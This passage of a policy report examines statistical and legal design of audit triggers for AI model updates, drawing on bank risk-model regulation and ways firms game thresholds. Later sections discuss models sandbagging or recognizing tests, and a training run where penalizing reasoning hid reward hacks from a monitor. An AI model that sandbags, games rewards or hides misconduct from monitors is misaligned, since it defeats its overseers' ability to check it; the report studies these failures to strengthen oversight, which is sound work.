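These tests are the easiest to write into a rule because they measure behavior that somebody has already named, but their results depend heavily on how they are run and scored. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which running each test item once missed 42 percent of the items that had reliably changed. In the paper's own comparison of commercial models, the latest update lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under looser scoring. A regulator would have to set the scoring method in advance, or a provider could argue for whichever one showed the least change.

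The grader can change too, since many tests use an AI model to score the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that graded essays, and each one made the grading harsher or more lenient. An auditor therefore has to keep the same grader or have the new one regrade the old answers.

#### Auditing agents

A fixed test can't find behavior that its designers didn't think of. An auditing agent is an AI model that a tester instructs to look for problems in another model. It writes its own prompts, reads the answers and follows up on anything suspicious.

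Auditing agents are better at suggesting fixed tests than at measuring divergence. An agent makes up its prompts as it goes, so two searches of the same model can find different things, and a new finding is not evidence that the model has changed. To check for a change, the tester has to run the prompts that produced the finding many times on both versions, which is impossible if the provider has retired the old one. The tester should also leave out the bad answers that led the agent to pick those prompts, because counting them would exaggerate the difference.

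### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a behavior appears in a share p of the old version's answers and a share q of the new version's. The usual approximation for the number of trials needed on each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, so the test will flag an unchanged model 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the test will detect a real change of this size 80 percent of the time.

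| Old rate | New rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 30 percent | About 290 |
| 2 percent | 3 percent | About 3,800 |
| 2 percent | 2.1 percent | About 315,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |

In the last row, the behavior has become twice as common but is still so rare that 235,000 trials would contain only about 24 instances from the old version and 47 from the new one. This is a serious limitation because the behaviors that worry regulators most, such as disabling a monitor, are usually rare. The trials also have to be independent. Running one prompt 3,800 times shows how often the behavior occurs on that prompt but gives very little information about other prompts.

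Large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million trials per version, the test would usually flag a rise from 2 percent to 2.06 percent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an effect far too small to matter to be statistically significant. Almost every update changes something, so if a rule required an audit after any significant difference, whether an audit happened would depend mainly on how many trials the tester ran.

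### Equivalence testing

A test for a difference assumes that nothing has changed unless the data show otherwise. Equivalence testing reverses this assumption and, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "shifts the burden of proof." The regulator sets a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and the provider has to show that the real change is smaller.

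The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out an equally large fall. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose an old model gave dangerous advice in 2 percent of trials and the margin is one percentage point:

| Trials per version | New rate | 90 percent interval for the change, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
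|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 percent | −0.9 to 1.3 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 2.2 percent | −0.1 to 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 percent | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| 100,000 | 2.2 percent | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, an ordinary test finds no difference, but 1,000 trials are too few to rule out a rise of more than a point. A provider might still present this result as proof that the model is as safe as before. In the bottom row, the model has almost certainly changed, but by too little to matter under this rule.

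If only a change for the worse matters, the provider can run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare it with the common practice of releasing an update unless testing has detected harm. In one of their calculations, an update lowers a score by four times the permitted amount, but the measurement is noisy. A provider following the common practice would release this update about 56 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent of the time using the non-inferiority test. Under the common practice, a provider is also more likely to be allowed to release an update if it tests less.

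When the three researchers tried the stricter method on models that recognize handwritten digits, it rejected every update because there was too little data to prove any of them safe. A small company with too little data might also have to keep an inferior old model. A regulator could reduce this problem by reserving equivalence tests for a few serious behaviors.

Someone also has to choose the margin, which can't be determined by statistics alone. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points, so it treats models as equally good in both languages even though four models' scores differed significantly, by up to 4.8 points. That margin seems reasonable for puzzles, but a rise of 4.8 points in how often a model explains how to make a nerve agent would be alarming. The regulator should set the margin before seeing any results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*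 (2026) notes that a margin calculated from the data only rules out effects of that size or larger and does not establish equivalence.

### Checking many behaviors every week

Suppose a regulator checks 200 behaviors every week, each at the 5 percent significance level. Even if the model never changes, the regulator should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a week, or about 520 a year, and a week without any would be extremely rare.

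The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent level by 200 and test each behavior at 0.025 percent. An unchanged model would then cause a false alarm in at most about one week in 20. But telling 2 percent from 3 percent would take about 9,900 trials per version instead of 3,800, or nearly two million trials a week on the current model for all 200 behaviors. Another solution is to run one joint test of whether anything has changed, as Facchini did with nine effects in the investment audit.

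If a stored baseline sample happens to contain unusually few examples of some behavior, every later check against it will seem to show a rise. Collecting a much larger sample for the baseline than for the weekly checks reduces this error.

The correction above also covers only one week, so false alarms would still accumulate over a year. Some tests, including the 2024 auditing test for behavioral shift, avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent over the whole monitoring period, however often the tester checks.

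Equivalence tests have the reverse problem if a provider must pass all of them. Adding tests doesn't increase the chance of approving an unsafe model, because the model must still pass the test for the behavior that makes it unsafe. But each added test makes a safe model less likely to pass the full set. An unchanged model with an 80 percent chance of passing each of 200 independent tests would almost never pass them all. To have a 90 percent chance of passing all 200, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance on each, which again requires many more trials.

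### Updates that are meant to change something

A developer may update a model to change its answers on some subject, so a good update could fail an equivalence test that covers every kind of prompt. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, suggest that the developer declare beforehand which requests the update should affect, and publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that it could not be changed unnoticed. The developer would then have to show that the model's decisions on other requests had hardly changed. This could be evidence that an update stayed within an FDA change control plan, or within the changes that a provider determined in advance under the EU AI Act.

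Ordinary fine-tuning did badly by this standard. When Usama and Qadir trained models on subjects such as medicine or law, or on a new policy, only about 7 to 36 percent of the decisions that changed were inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9 percent of the decisions on other subjects. A test of average accuracy would have missed this, because the gains and losses nearly canceled out and accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points.

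The results were much better when they also trained the new version to reproduce the old version's decisions on other prompts. They could then show, with a few hundred to a few thousand samples, that no more than 5 percent of decisions outside the declared area had changed. The samples did not need correct answers because the test only compares the two versions.

These results come mainly from multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11 to 21 percent of its responses, and no update passed. A regulator could therefore use the method for a hiring tool but not yet for a general chatbot. Even for the hiring tool, a 5 percent limit might be too loose, because the permitted changes could all affect the same small group of applicants.

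### Variation between training runs

An auditor who compares one old model with one new model can show that the deployed model has changed. But they can't tell whether new data or a new training method caused the change, no matter how many prompts they use, because retraining with the same data and method can also change the results.

In an October 2026 paper, Choi and colleagues found that developers rarely document this variation. They looked at 300 widely downloaded fine-tuned models, four of which had no documentation. The developers of three models reported results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training fails.

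Averaging several runs doesn't solve the problem. Of the 36 recipes that Choi and colleagues tested, 27 had an average score above the pass mark, but 15 of those 27 fell below it in more than one run in ten. They propose a "recipe card" that lists the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in 59 runs, a developer can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is at most 3.8 percent. With three failures in 59 runs, the bound rises to 11 percent, so the recipe would not meet a 10 percent limit even though only 5 percent of its runs failed. A developer would need 459 runs without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that a recipe fails no more than one time in 100.

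Developers can often reduce the failure rate. Mistral-7B failed in 21 percent of runs under one recipe and 2 percent under another. The second recipe used longer training with smaller steps, among other differences. For models that take little compute to retrain, measuring the divergence between several runs of the same recipe would also make sense. Ordinary retraining would exceed a drift threshold set below that level.

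### A fall in urgent-care advice

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, trace one change in a model's behavior from measurement to its possible legal consequences. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations and used software to search the answers for phrases that recommended immediate help. The original model recommended it in 27 of the 93 cases (29.0 percent) and the fine-tuned model in 10 (10.8 percent).

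Their design deals with several of the problems above. They counted a change as a behavioral shift only if it was statistically significant and exceeded 10 points. They repeated the harmful training with three random seeds, and the rate was always between 8.6 and 10.8 percent, so the fall was not due to a single unusual run. They also trained a control model in the same way on correct medical advice. Its rate was 36.6 percent, which was not significantly different from the original, so medical fine-tuning in general did not cause the fall.

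To find where the model had changed, the researchers compared the two versions' internal activations on the same prompts. The biggest difference was in the third layer from the end. The rate recovered to 22.6 percent when they replaced the new version's activations in that layer with the old version's, but the same replacement in an early layer did not help. This is good evidence that the change in the late layer was partly responsible. In three larger models, however, their simplest similarity measure picked out the final layer, which is uninformative because replacing it just reproduces the old model's output. They had to adjust the measure and still had to choose a different layer by hand for two of the models. For now, comparing internal representations is more useful for investigating a known change than for triggering an audit automatically.

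The legal part is a sample report that matches the evidence to Articles 3(23), 12 and 73 of the EU AI Act, to California's SB 53 and to Chinese rules on generative AI. It does not conclude that any of these laws would apply. It notes that Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification, sets no numerical threshold, and it treats the need for a new conformity assessment as a legal question. The report is a useful model for the file a provider might give an auditor, but the statistics don't settle whether the law requires an audit.

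The experiment also illustrates how every measure based on divergence can miss problems the original model already had. That model recommended immediate help in fewer than three of every ten urgent cases, at least by the software's count, which may have missed unusual wording. An update that left this alarming rate unchanged would have shown no divergence. The baseline needs its own audit before anyone uses it to judge later versions.

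### The Agent Stability Index

A regulator might want one number that summarizes all the ways a system can drift. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes such a number for groups of AI agents that work together. Its Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures include how similar the answers are over time, which tools the agents use, how often the agents agree and how often a human has to step in. The baseline is the group's first 20 interactions. Rath counts drift as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

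All of Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, in which the rate of successful tasks was 87.3 percent in stable systems and 50.6 percent in drifting ones. The simulation also generated the labels that marked answers as right or wrong. Rath modeled how agents based on GPT-4 and two Claude models might behave and did not observe any in use, so the figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often or how fast real agents drift.

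Even with better data, the index could also miss a severe change in a single behavior, because no measure contributes more than 0.10 to the total. If two measures fell from perfect to zero and the others were unchanged, the index would still be at least 0.80. The rate of human intervention, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator", contributes less than 0.07, so it could not trip the trigger alone even if people suddenly had to correct the agents on every task. A regulator would do better to set a separate limit for each behavior it considers serious.

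## How a behavior trigger could be gamed

A company can avoid audits under a behavior trigger by keeping its model's behavior steady, which is the rule's purpose, or by influencing what the rule compares, measures or covers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the legal term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and predicts how companies might do this under the EU AI Act. Compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A company that found a lawful way around the rules would avoid both costs.

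Their taxonomy has three tiers:

- Scope: the company arranges its business so that the Act does not apply, for example by having a person outside the EU turn the system's output into a decision.
- Exemptions: the company presents commercial work as scientific research, or releases a model as open source while withholding what others would need to use it.
- Categories: the company accepts that the Act applies but gets its product, or its own role, into a category with fewer duties.

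The Act was too new for Yew and colleagues to observe much of this, so they argue mostly by analogy. There is better evidence from banking, where rules since the 1990s have attached legal consequences to a statistical mismatch between a bank's risk model and its actual results, and researchers have studied how banks respond.

### How regulators test bank risk models

Banks have to fund part of their trading with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Large banks can use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need if a regulator approves. These models produce a figure called value-at-risk, or VaR. At the usual 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than this amount on only one trading day in 100. If a bank reports a VaR of $10 million for a day and loses $12 million that day, regulators call the loss an exception.

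The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, sets the international standard in its *Internal models approach*, which takes effect through national law. The standard requires backtesting, or comparing the model's past estimates with what happened. The number of exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, puts the bank in one of three zones. The multiplier is used to calculate the bank's capital requirement.

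| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Usually none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | A higher capital requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | A higher capital requirement, or a ban on using the model |

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 days. If exceptions occur independently, it will still fall in the amber zone about 11 percent of the time, but in the red zone only about once in 4,000 times. The Basel Committee therefore treats amber as grounds for doubt and red as almost certain proof of a problem.

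Backtesting can miss a model that gets the overall amount of risk right for the wrong reasons. The standard therefore adds a profit-and-loss attribution test for each trading desk. The test compares two figures for every day: the profit or loss that the risk model calculates, and the one that the bank's main pricing systems calculate for the same positions. It uses two statistics:

- The Spearman correlation ranks the 250 days from worst to best under each calculation and measures how well the rankings agree. Perfect agreement scores 1.
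- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the risk model shows a loss of at least $1 million on 20 days and the pricing systems show one on 55 days, the gap at that point is 35/250, or 0.14.

A desk is green if its correlation is above 0.80 and its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is below 0.09. It is red if its correlation is below 0.70 or its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is above 0.12. Any other desk is amber and faces a capital surcharge. A red desk has to use the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model until it returns to green and meets the backtesting limits.

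The correlation and the largest gap can each reveal an error that the other misses. A risk model that always showed exactly half the true profit or loss would rank the days perfectly, but the largest gap would be about 0.16 if daily results followed a bell curve. A model that had the right spread of results but on the wrong days would have no gap and a poor correlation. A test of an AI model could likewise compare individual answers as well as averages.

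### Under-reporting when capital is short

A bank that reports too low a VaR needs less capital immediately, and its requirement rises later only if there are enough exceptions. Suppose it understates its risk by 20 percent and its daily results follow a bell curve. It should expect about eight exceptions a year, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of staying in the green zone. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 1.88. If the understatement carries through to the whole capital calculation, the bank will need capital of 0.8 × 1.88, or about 1.50, times its true risk estimate, the same as an honest bank in the green zone. The higher multiplier cancels the saving from then on, but the bank keeps what it has already gained.

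*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks respond to this incentive, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An honest bank should have an exception on about one day in 100 however much risk it takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an overall average of 0.54 per quarter. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20 percent.

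Begley and colleagues could not observe the under-reporting directly. A bank caught unprepared by the 2008 crisis might have both lost capital and had a failing risk model, without any intent to mislead. They allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them. They also looked at the threshold between the green zone and the yellow zone, as amber was then called, because a bank already in the yellow zone has less reason to avoid further exceptions. Banks expected to be in the yellow zone averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those expected to be in the green zone. This result is weaker because it rests on only 24 yellow-zone observations, and the exceptions may have continued because the banks' models were still bad.

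*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) provides separate evidence from loans by comparing banks that had joined the same lending syndicates. Banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates. Because the banks shared syndicates, it is harder to attribute this gap to differences in the loans.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, a portfolio of credit derivatives (contracts whose payouts depend on whether borrowers default) pushed JPMorgan Chase above its VaR limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the unit responsible hurriedly adopted a new risk model while the bank was still over the limit. The new model immediately halved the portfolio's VaR, which ended the breach and allowed riskier trading. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

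A bank may have good reasons to replace a risk model, and the unit's analysts had argued that the old one overstated risk. But the new model contained formula errors and depended on manual data entry, and the bank revoked it on May 10. The Subcommittee also found that staff had tried to lower their risk results by manipulating models.

In April the bank published a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the unit, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter. The old method gave $129 million. Investors comparing the published figures would have seen almost no change, because the bank had changed its method along with the portfolio. By April 2013 the bank was on at least its fourth model for the position since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

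The limit in this case was the bank's own, not the Basel trigger, but the bank still should have obtained approval for the new model from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and it did not. It did tell the agency beforehand that the model would reduce the unit's VaR by 44 percent, and the agency raised no concerns. A duty to disclose changes is therefore of little use if the regulator does not follow up.

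### Attacks on the baseline

A company can avoid a trigger that covers only unforeseen behavior by claiming to have foreseen almost everything. Yew and colleagues point out that companies may also be tempted to do the opposite and define a product's intended purpose narrowly. A customer who uses the product beyond that purpose may then become its legal provider and take over the duties. A hiring vendor could do both by declaring that its tool is only for entry-level retail jobs and that "scores may vary after updates".

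Companies would have less reason to make broad declarations if doing so had a drawback. Banking rules work this way, because a bank that reports an excessive VaR will have few exceptions but will need more capital. An AI law could require companies to publish a predicted rate for every declared behavior and support it with test results, and it could impose fines for declarations that lack evidence. A vendor that wanted permission to change 10 percent of its recommendations would then have to tell its customers to expect that.

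The banking evidence suggests that such costs would help but not solve the problem. Between 2002 and 2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when accurate estimates should have produced about 0.63, so they were apparently overstating their risk even though it cost them capital. The drug rule on unexpected effects offers another safeguard, since it treats a reaction as unexpected if the list of known reactions describes it too vaguely.

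A company can also keep replacing the baseline, so that each release is compared only with the one before it. The regulator should keep older answers for comparison and, whenever the measuring method changes, have the old and new methods run side by side. JPMorgan's two figures for the same quarter are good evidence for doing this.

A subtler tactic is to loosen a model's safeguards just before the regulator records the baseline, so that later permissive behavior does not count as a change. Recording the baseline on an unannounced date or auditing the baseline itself would make this harder.

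### Attacks on the measure

Yew and colleagues call it "benchmark shopping" when a developer chooses the tests that make its model look least risky. They cite research on "fairwashing" in which Aïvodji and colleagues showed that software can search systematically for a measure of fairness that makes an unfair decision look justified.

The same approach would work against the invented city rule for hiring software, which lets recommendations change on at most 5 percent of 1,000 stored applications. Suppose the vendor picked the applications, and 950 of them came from people so well or badly qualified that no plausible update would change the result. The vendor could then reverse its recommendations for all 50 borderline applicants without exceeding the limit. If it knew which applications the city had stored, it could also train each new version to repeat the old recommendations on those and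 let its recommendations on all other applications change.

Both tactics are harder if the regulator draws the test prompts from real use and keeps them secret. It could publish a second set of similar prompts for companies to practice on. If a new version changed 1 percent of its answers on the published set and 9 percent on the secret one, the regulator could reasonably suspect that the company had trained on the published set. To be fair to companies, the regulator should still publish which behaviors it tests and how it scores them.

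Secret prompts don't stay secret for long when a model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider receives every prompt. The regulator would have to replace them regularly and send some through ordinary customer accounts. This seems affordable, given how cheaply Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints, but their study doesn't show whether a provider could spot an inspector if it tried.

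A company could also repeat a test until the model passes. If a changed model has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts give it a 67 percent chance of passing at least once. A rule could require the company to register each test before running it and to report every result. It could also count a missing result as a failure, as the Basel Committee does when a bank can't produce its value-at-risk figure or its profit and loss for a day.

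### Attacks on the threshold

A company can split one large change into several small ones, each below the threshold. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline reveals the total change, as in the earlier example of the hiring tool's 20 updates. The argument for this method is mainly arithmetic, though CERRE and the FDA both suggest checking for accumulated changes.

A fixed baseline will not stop a company from moving up to the threshold and staying there. If many vendors reported changes of 4.8 or 4.9 percent and almost none reported 5.1, the regulator should suspect that they were managing their figures, because such a cluster is hard to explain by chance. Begley and colleagues looked for a similar sign when they compared banks on either side of a zone boundary. A single company's figure just below the limit is only weak evidence that the company managed it.

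Random audits would also give companies less reason to aim just below the threshold, because they could still be audited there. Begley and colleagues cite an economic theory that supports this, Gary Becker's argument that a regulator doesn't need to catch every violation if it punishes the ones it catches heavily enough. The theory depends on companies caring about a penalty they might receive much later, and a bank short of capital may not.

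### Attacks on the legal category

When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues expect similar workarounds with AI. A business that adapts a high-risk system might use prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that it has not made a substantial modification, even if the effect on the system's behavior is the same.

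That argument might fail, since the Act's definition of a substantial modification does not require a change to the weights. A clearer rule would base the trigger on how a change affects behavior, regardless of how the change was made. The Claude Code complaints of 2026, which did not involve the weights, support this approach.

A company could also rename a model. If a rule requires a comparison only when a product keeps its name, the company can retire the old model and launch the changed one as a new product with a fresh baseline. To prevent this, a law could require a replacement to be compared with the baseline of the model whose customers it takes over. Facchini's investment audit showed that this is feasible by putting the same prompts to retired models' successors. But a new model might legitimately behave very differently, so the law should not presume that a change is bad.

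A company might also avoid an audit by continuing to call a release a test. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to CERRE, providers commonly send some users of a live service to an updated version and compare the results, which could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act has a separate route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with registration, a testing plan, official oversight and informed consent, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Limiting how many users a test may involve and how long it may last would reduce the ambiguity.

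Some providers can also classify their own products out of the high-risk rules. A hiring vendor might claim that its tool performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, though market surveillance authorities can overrule it. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments instead of relying so much on the company's own judgment. The banking evidence somewhat supports this, since banks' own estimates were least reliable when accurate ones would have cost them most.

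### Models that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests but not in ordinary driving. Researchers helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. Yew and colleagues compare the deception to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. They cite an experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to sandbag.

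A language model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in real use, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test transcripts from real ones, though less reliably than people could. Developers now check for this problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

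A model may recognize a test and still behave as it always does, so recognition alone doesn't prove misconduct. But it weakens any trigger that relies only on formal tests. The best countermeasure is probably to compare test results with behavior in real use, as road measurements did for Volkswagen and as the attribution test does for banks. An auditor could take a random sample of real requests, remove personal details, and check whether the model refuses, cheats or exceeds its permissions about as often as it did in tests. Very rare behavior would still be hard to find this way.

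#### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

A monitor can search a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a developer might be tempted to penalize the model whenever such signs appear. Google's report describes what happened when training put this kind of pressure on the written reasoning in a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

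| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26 percent |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

A monitor that counted only the model's mentions of hacking would have recorded a large improvement, even though the solutions showed more signs of cheating. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. However, this was only one small run, and the features measure cheating only indirectly.

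Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A regulator could ask developers to disclose whether training put such pressure on the reasoning, even by accident. The regulator should also base the trigger on actions, such as changed files or recorded sales, and use the reasoning mainly to find cases worth investigating.

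Even without such training, models differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all current models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. A regulator would therefore have had no way to tell that a trigger based on written reasoning would be less reliable for that model.

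### When finding a surprise brings an audit

If every surprise can lead to an audit, a company can reduce its audits by looking for fewer surprises. It might cancel an exploratory test, end an investigation early or keep an awkward result out of writing. At JPMorgan, for example, the Subcommittee found that a colleague had warned an analyst not to discuss in emails a plan to make the portfolio's risk look as low as possible.

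A penalty for concealment helps only if the company has found something to conceal. To catch behavior the company never looked for, the law needs to require a minimum program of testing, including some open-ended searches by outsiders. If serious undocumented behavior also counted as unexpected, a company couldn't avoid an audit by not knowing about it.

Once a company has found a surprising behavior, reporting it has to cost less than hiding it. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and a hidden behavior has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. A company that cares only about money will report the behavior only if the penalty for hiding it is more than $5 million. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the penalty has to be more than $100 million. Begley and colleagues cite a model by Kaplow and Shavell in which the best policy is often a smaller but certain sanction for those who report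 themselves. They add that such models leave out the fact that money can be worth much more to a bank during a crisis than afterward. An AI company might similarly be most tempted to hide a problem just before a major release.

The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to a confidential system within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Aviation's excellent safety record is encouraging, but it has many causes, and it's unclear how much the waiver contributed. An AI regulator could likewise waive fines for prompt reports while still requiring the company to fix the problem. It should not waive them for companies that repeatedly report the same fault without correcting it.

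Protecting whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery. In the example above, raising that chance from 20 to 50 percent would reduce the necessary penalty from $5 million to $2 million. The FRONTIER Act would let the public submit incident reports, but it leaves out the whistleblower protections in the earlier discussion draft, so an employee who reported a hidden problem could still be fired.

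Records matter too, because an employee's account is easier to dismiss without them. British rules required JPMorgan's London traders to record their calls. The bank told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it came to believe the traders had misstated the portfolio's value only after it reviewed those recordings in June 2012. In May, an internal review of the prices themselves had generally upheld them. An equivalent rule for AI developers would require them to keep test results, including those from abandoned tests, and records of who decided to stop looking.

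## What a tripped trigger should lead to, and how it compares with other triggers

A regulator can respond to a tripped trigger with anything from a note in a file to an order to shut the model down. The response should be milder when the trigger is vaguer, because people will often disagree about whether a vague condition has occurred, and a mistaken shutdown does far more harm than a mistaken note.

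### A ladder of responses

| Step | What happens | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The developer logs the behavior and keeps the evidence | Anything its staff did not expect |
| Notify | The developer tells the regulator | A serious behavior that its documentation does not list |
| Re-test | The developer or regulator repeats a set of tests | A measured change larger than a set margin |
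| Outside audit | An independent organization examines the model | A re-test that confirms a harmful change, or evidence against a written safety conclusion |
| Restriction | The regulator limits certain uses, customers or tools | A finding that those uses are dangerous |
| Suspension | The regulator stops all use of the model | A written finding of severe and imminent danger |

A trigger worded as loosely as "unexpected behavior" should lead only to the first step. Logging a harmless oddity takes a developer a few minutes, but a developer that has to withdraw its model may lose its customers. The steps don't have to come in order. If an agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, the regulator should restrict it that day and commission the audit afterward.

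*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) offers a scale that a regulator could attach to such a ladder. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and grades the evidence that AI systems are escaping human control. Drift in behavior is one of its seven warning signs. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

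The scale has no legal duties attached, but level 1 could lead to a record, level 2 to a notice and a re-test, and level 3 to an audit. Its weakness for this purpose is that the lower levels depend on how common a behavior is, not how dangerous it is. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would be a good reason for an audit, but it began in a test and happened once, so it might rank only at level 1 or 2 unless the break-in counted as measurable harm.

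As the most severe response, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this only as a present or impending catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the secretary's judgment. To limit that judgment, the bill requires a final order to include the facts behind it and every order to state the conditions for lifting it. An order could also cover only some uses or customers, so the secretary could cut off a model's access to outside networks while leaving the chatbot running.

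Restoring an earlier version is an exception to the rule that strong measures need clear triggers. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o in April 2025, and users lost little. If the earlier version is still available and has passed an audit, a regulator could reasonably ask for a temporary return to it on weaker evidence than it would need for a suspension.

### Why penalties need clearer wording than reports

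Under the US Constitution, a law can be void for vagueness if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court held in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that civil penalties can rest on vaguer wording than criminal ones because the consequences of vagueness are less severe. The Court also allows more vagueness in business regulation because companies can consult the law, and sometimes the regulator, before they act.

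Companies still have some protection. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside findings that two networks had broadcast indecent material, because the regulator had not warned them that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity would count. Fox had not been fined, but the Court held that the damage to its reputation, and the chance that the regulator would use the finding against it later, were enough to require fair warning.

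European Union law reaches a similar result through the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee how they apply. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

Suppose a law fined developers up to $2 million a day for failing to report "novel behavior". A developer that had not reported that its chatbot had started writing limericks could fairly argue that it had no notice that the law covered this. The phrase would be much less objectionable in a rule that only required developers to log novel behavior and show the log to the regulator on request. The regulator could then penalize something definite, such as ignoring a written request for the log.

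The FRONTIER Act partly works this way. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, called an independent verification organization. The assessor would have to file an extra report within seven days of determining that "emergent model capabilities", new information or a material change has invalidated one of its earlier conclusions. The bill doesn't define "emergent", but the developer never has to interpret the word, because its own duty is to reply in writing within seven days of receiving the report. A developer that missed this deadline could owe up to $1 million a day, but it would struggle to argue that the rule was unclear.

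The bill is less carefully drafted on changes that developers make themselves. Developers would have to publish a new report on any model with a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is close to circular, because a developer has to know whether a change calls for an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The definition is also about deployment, with examples such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, so it's unclear whether it covers retraining that leaves the product looking the same.

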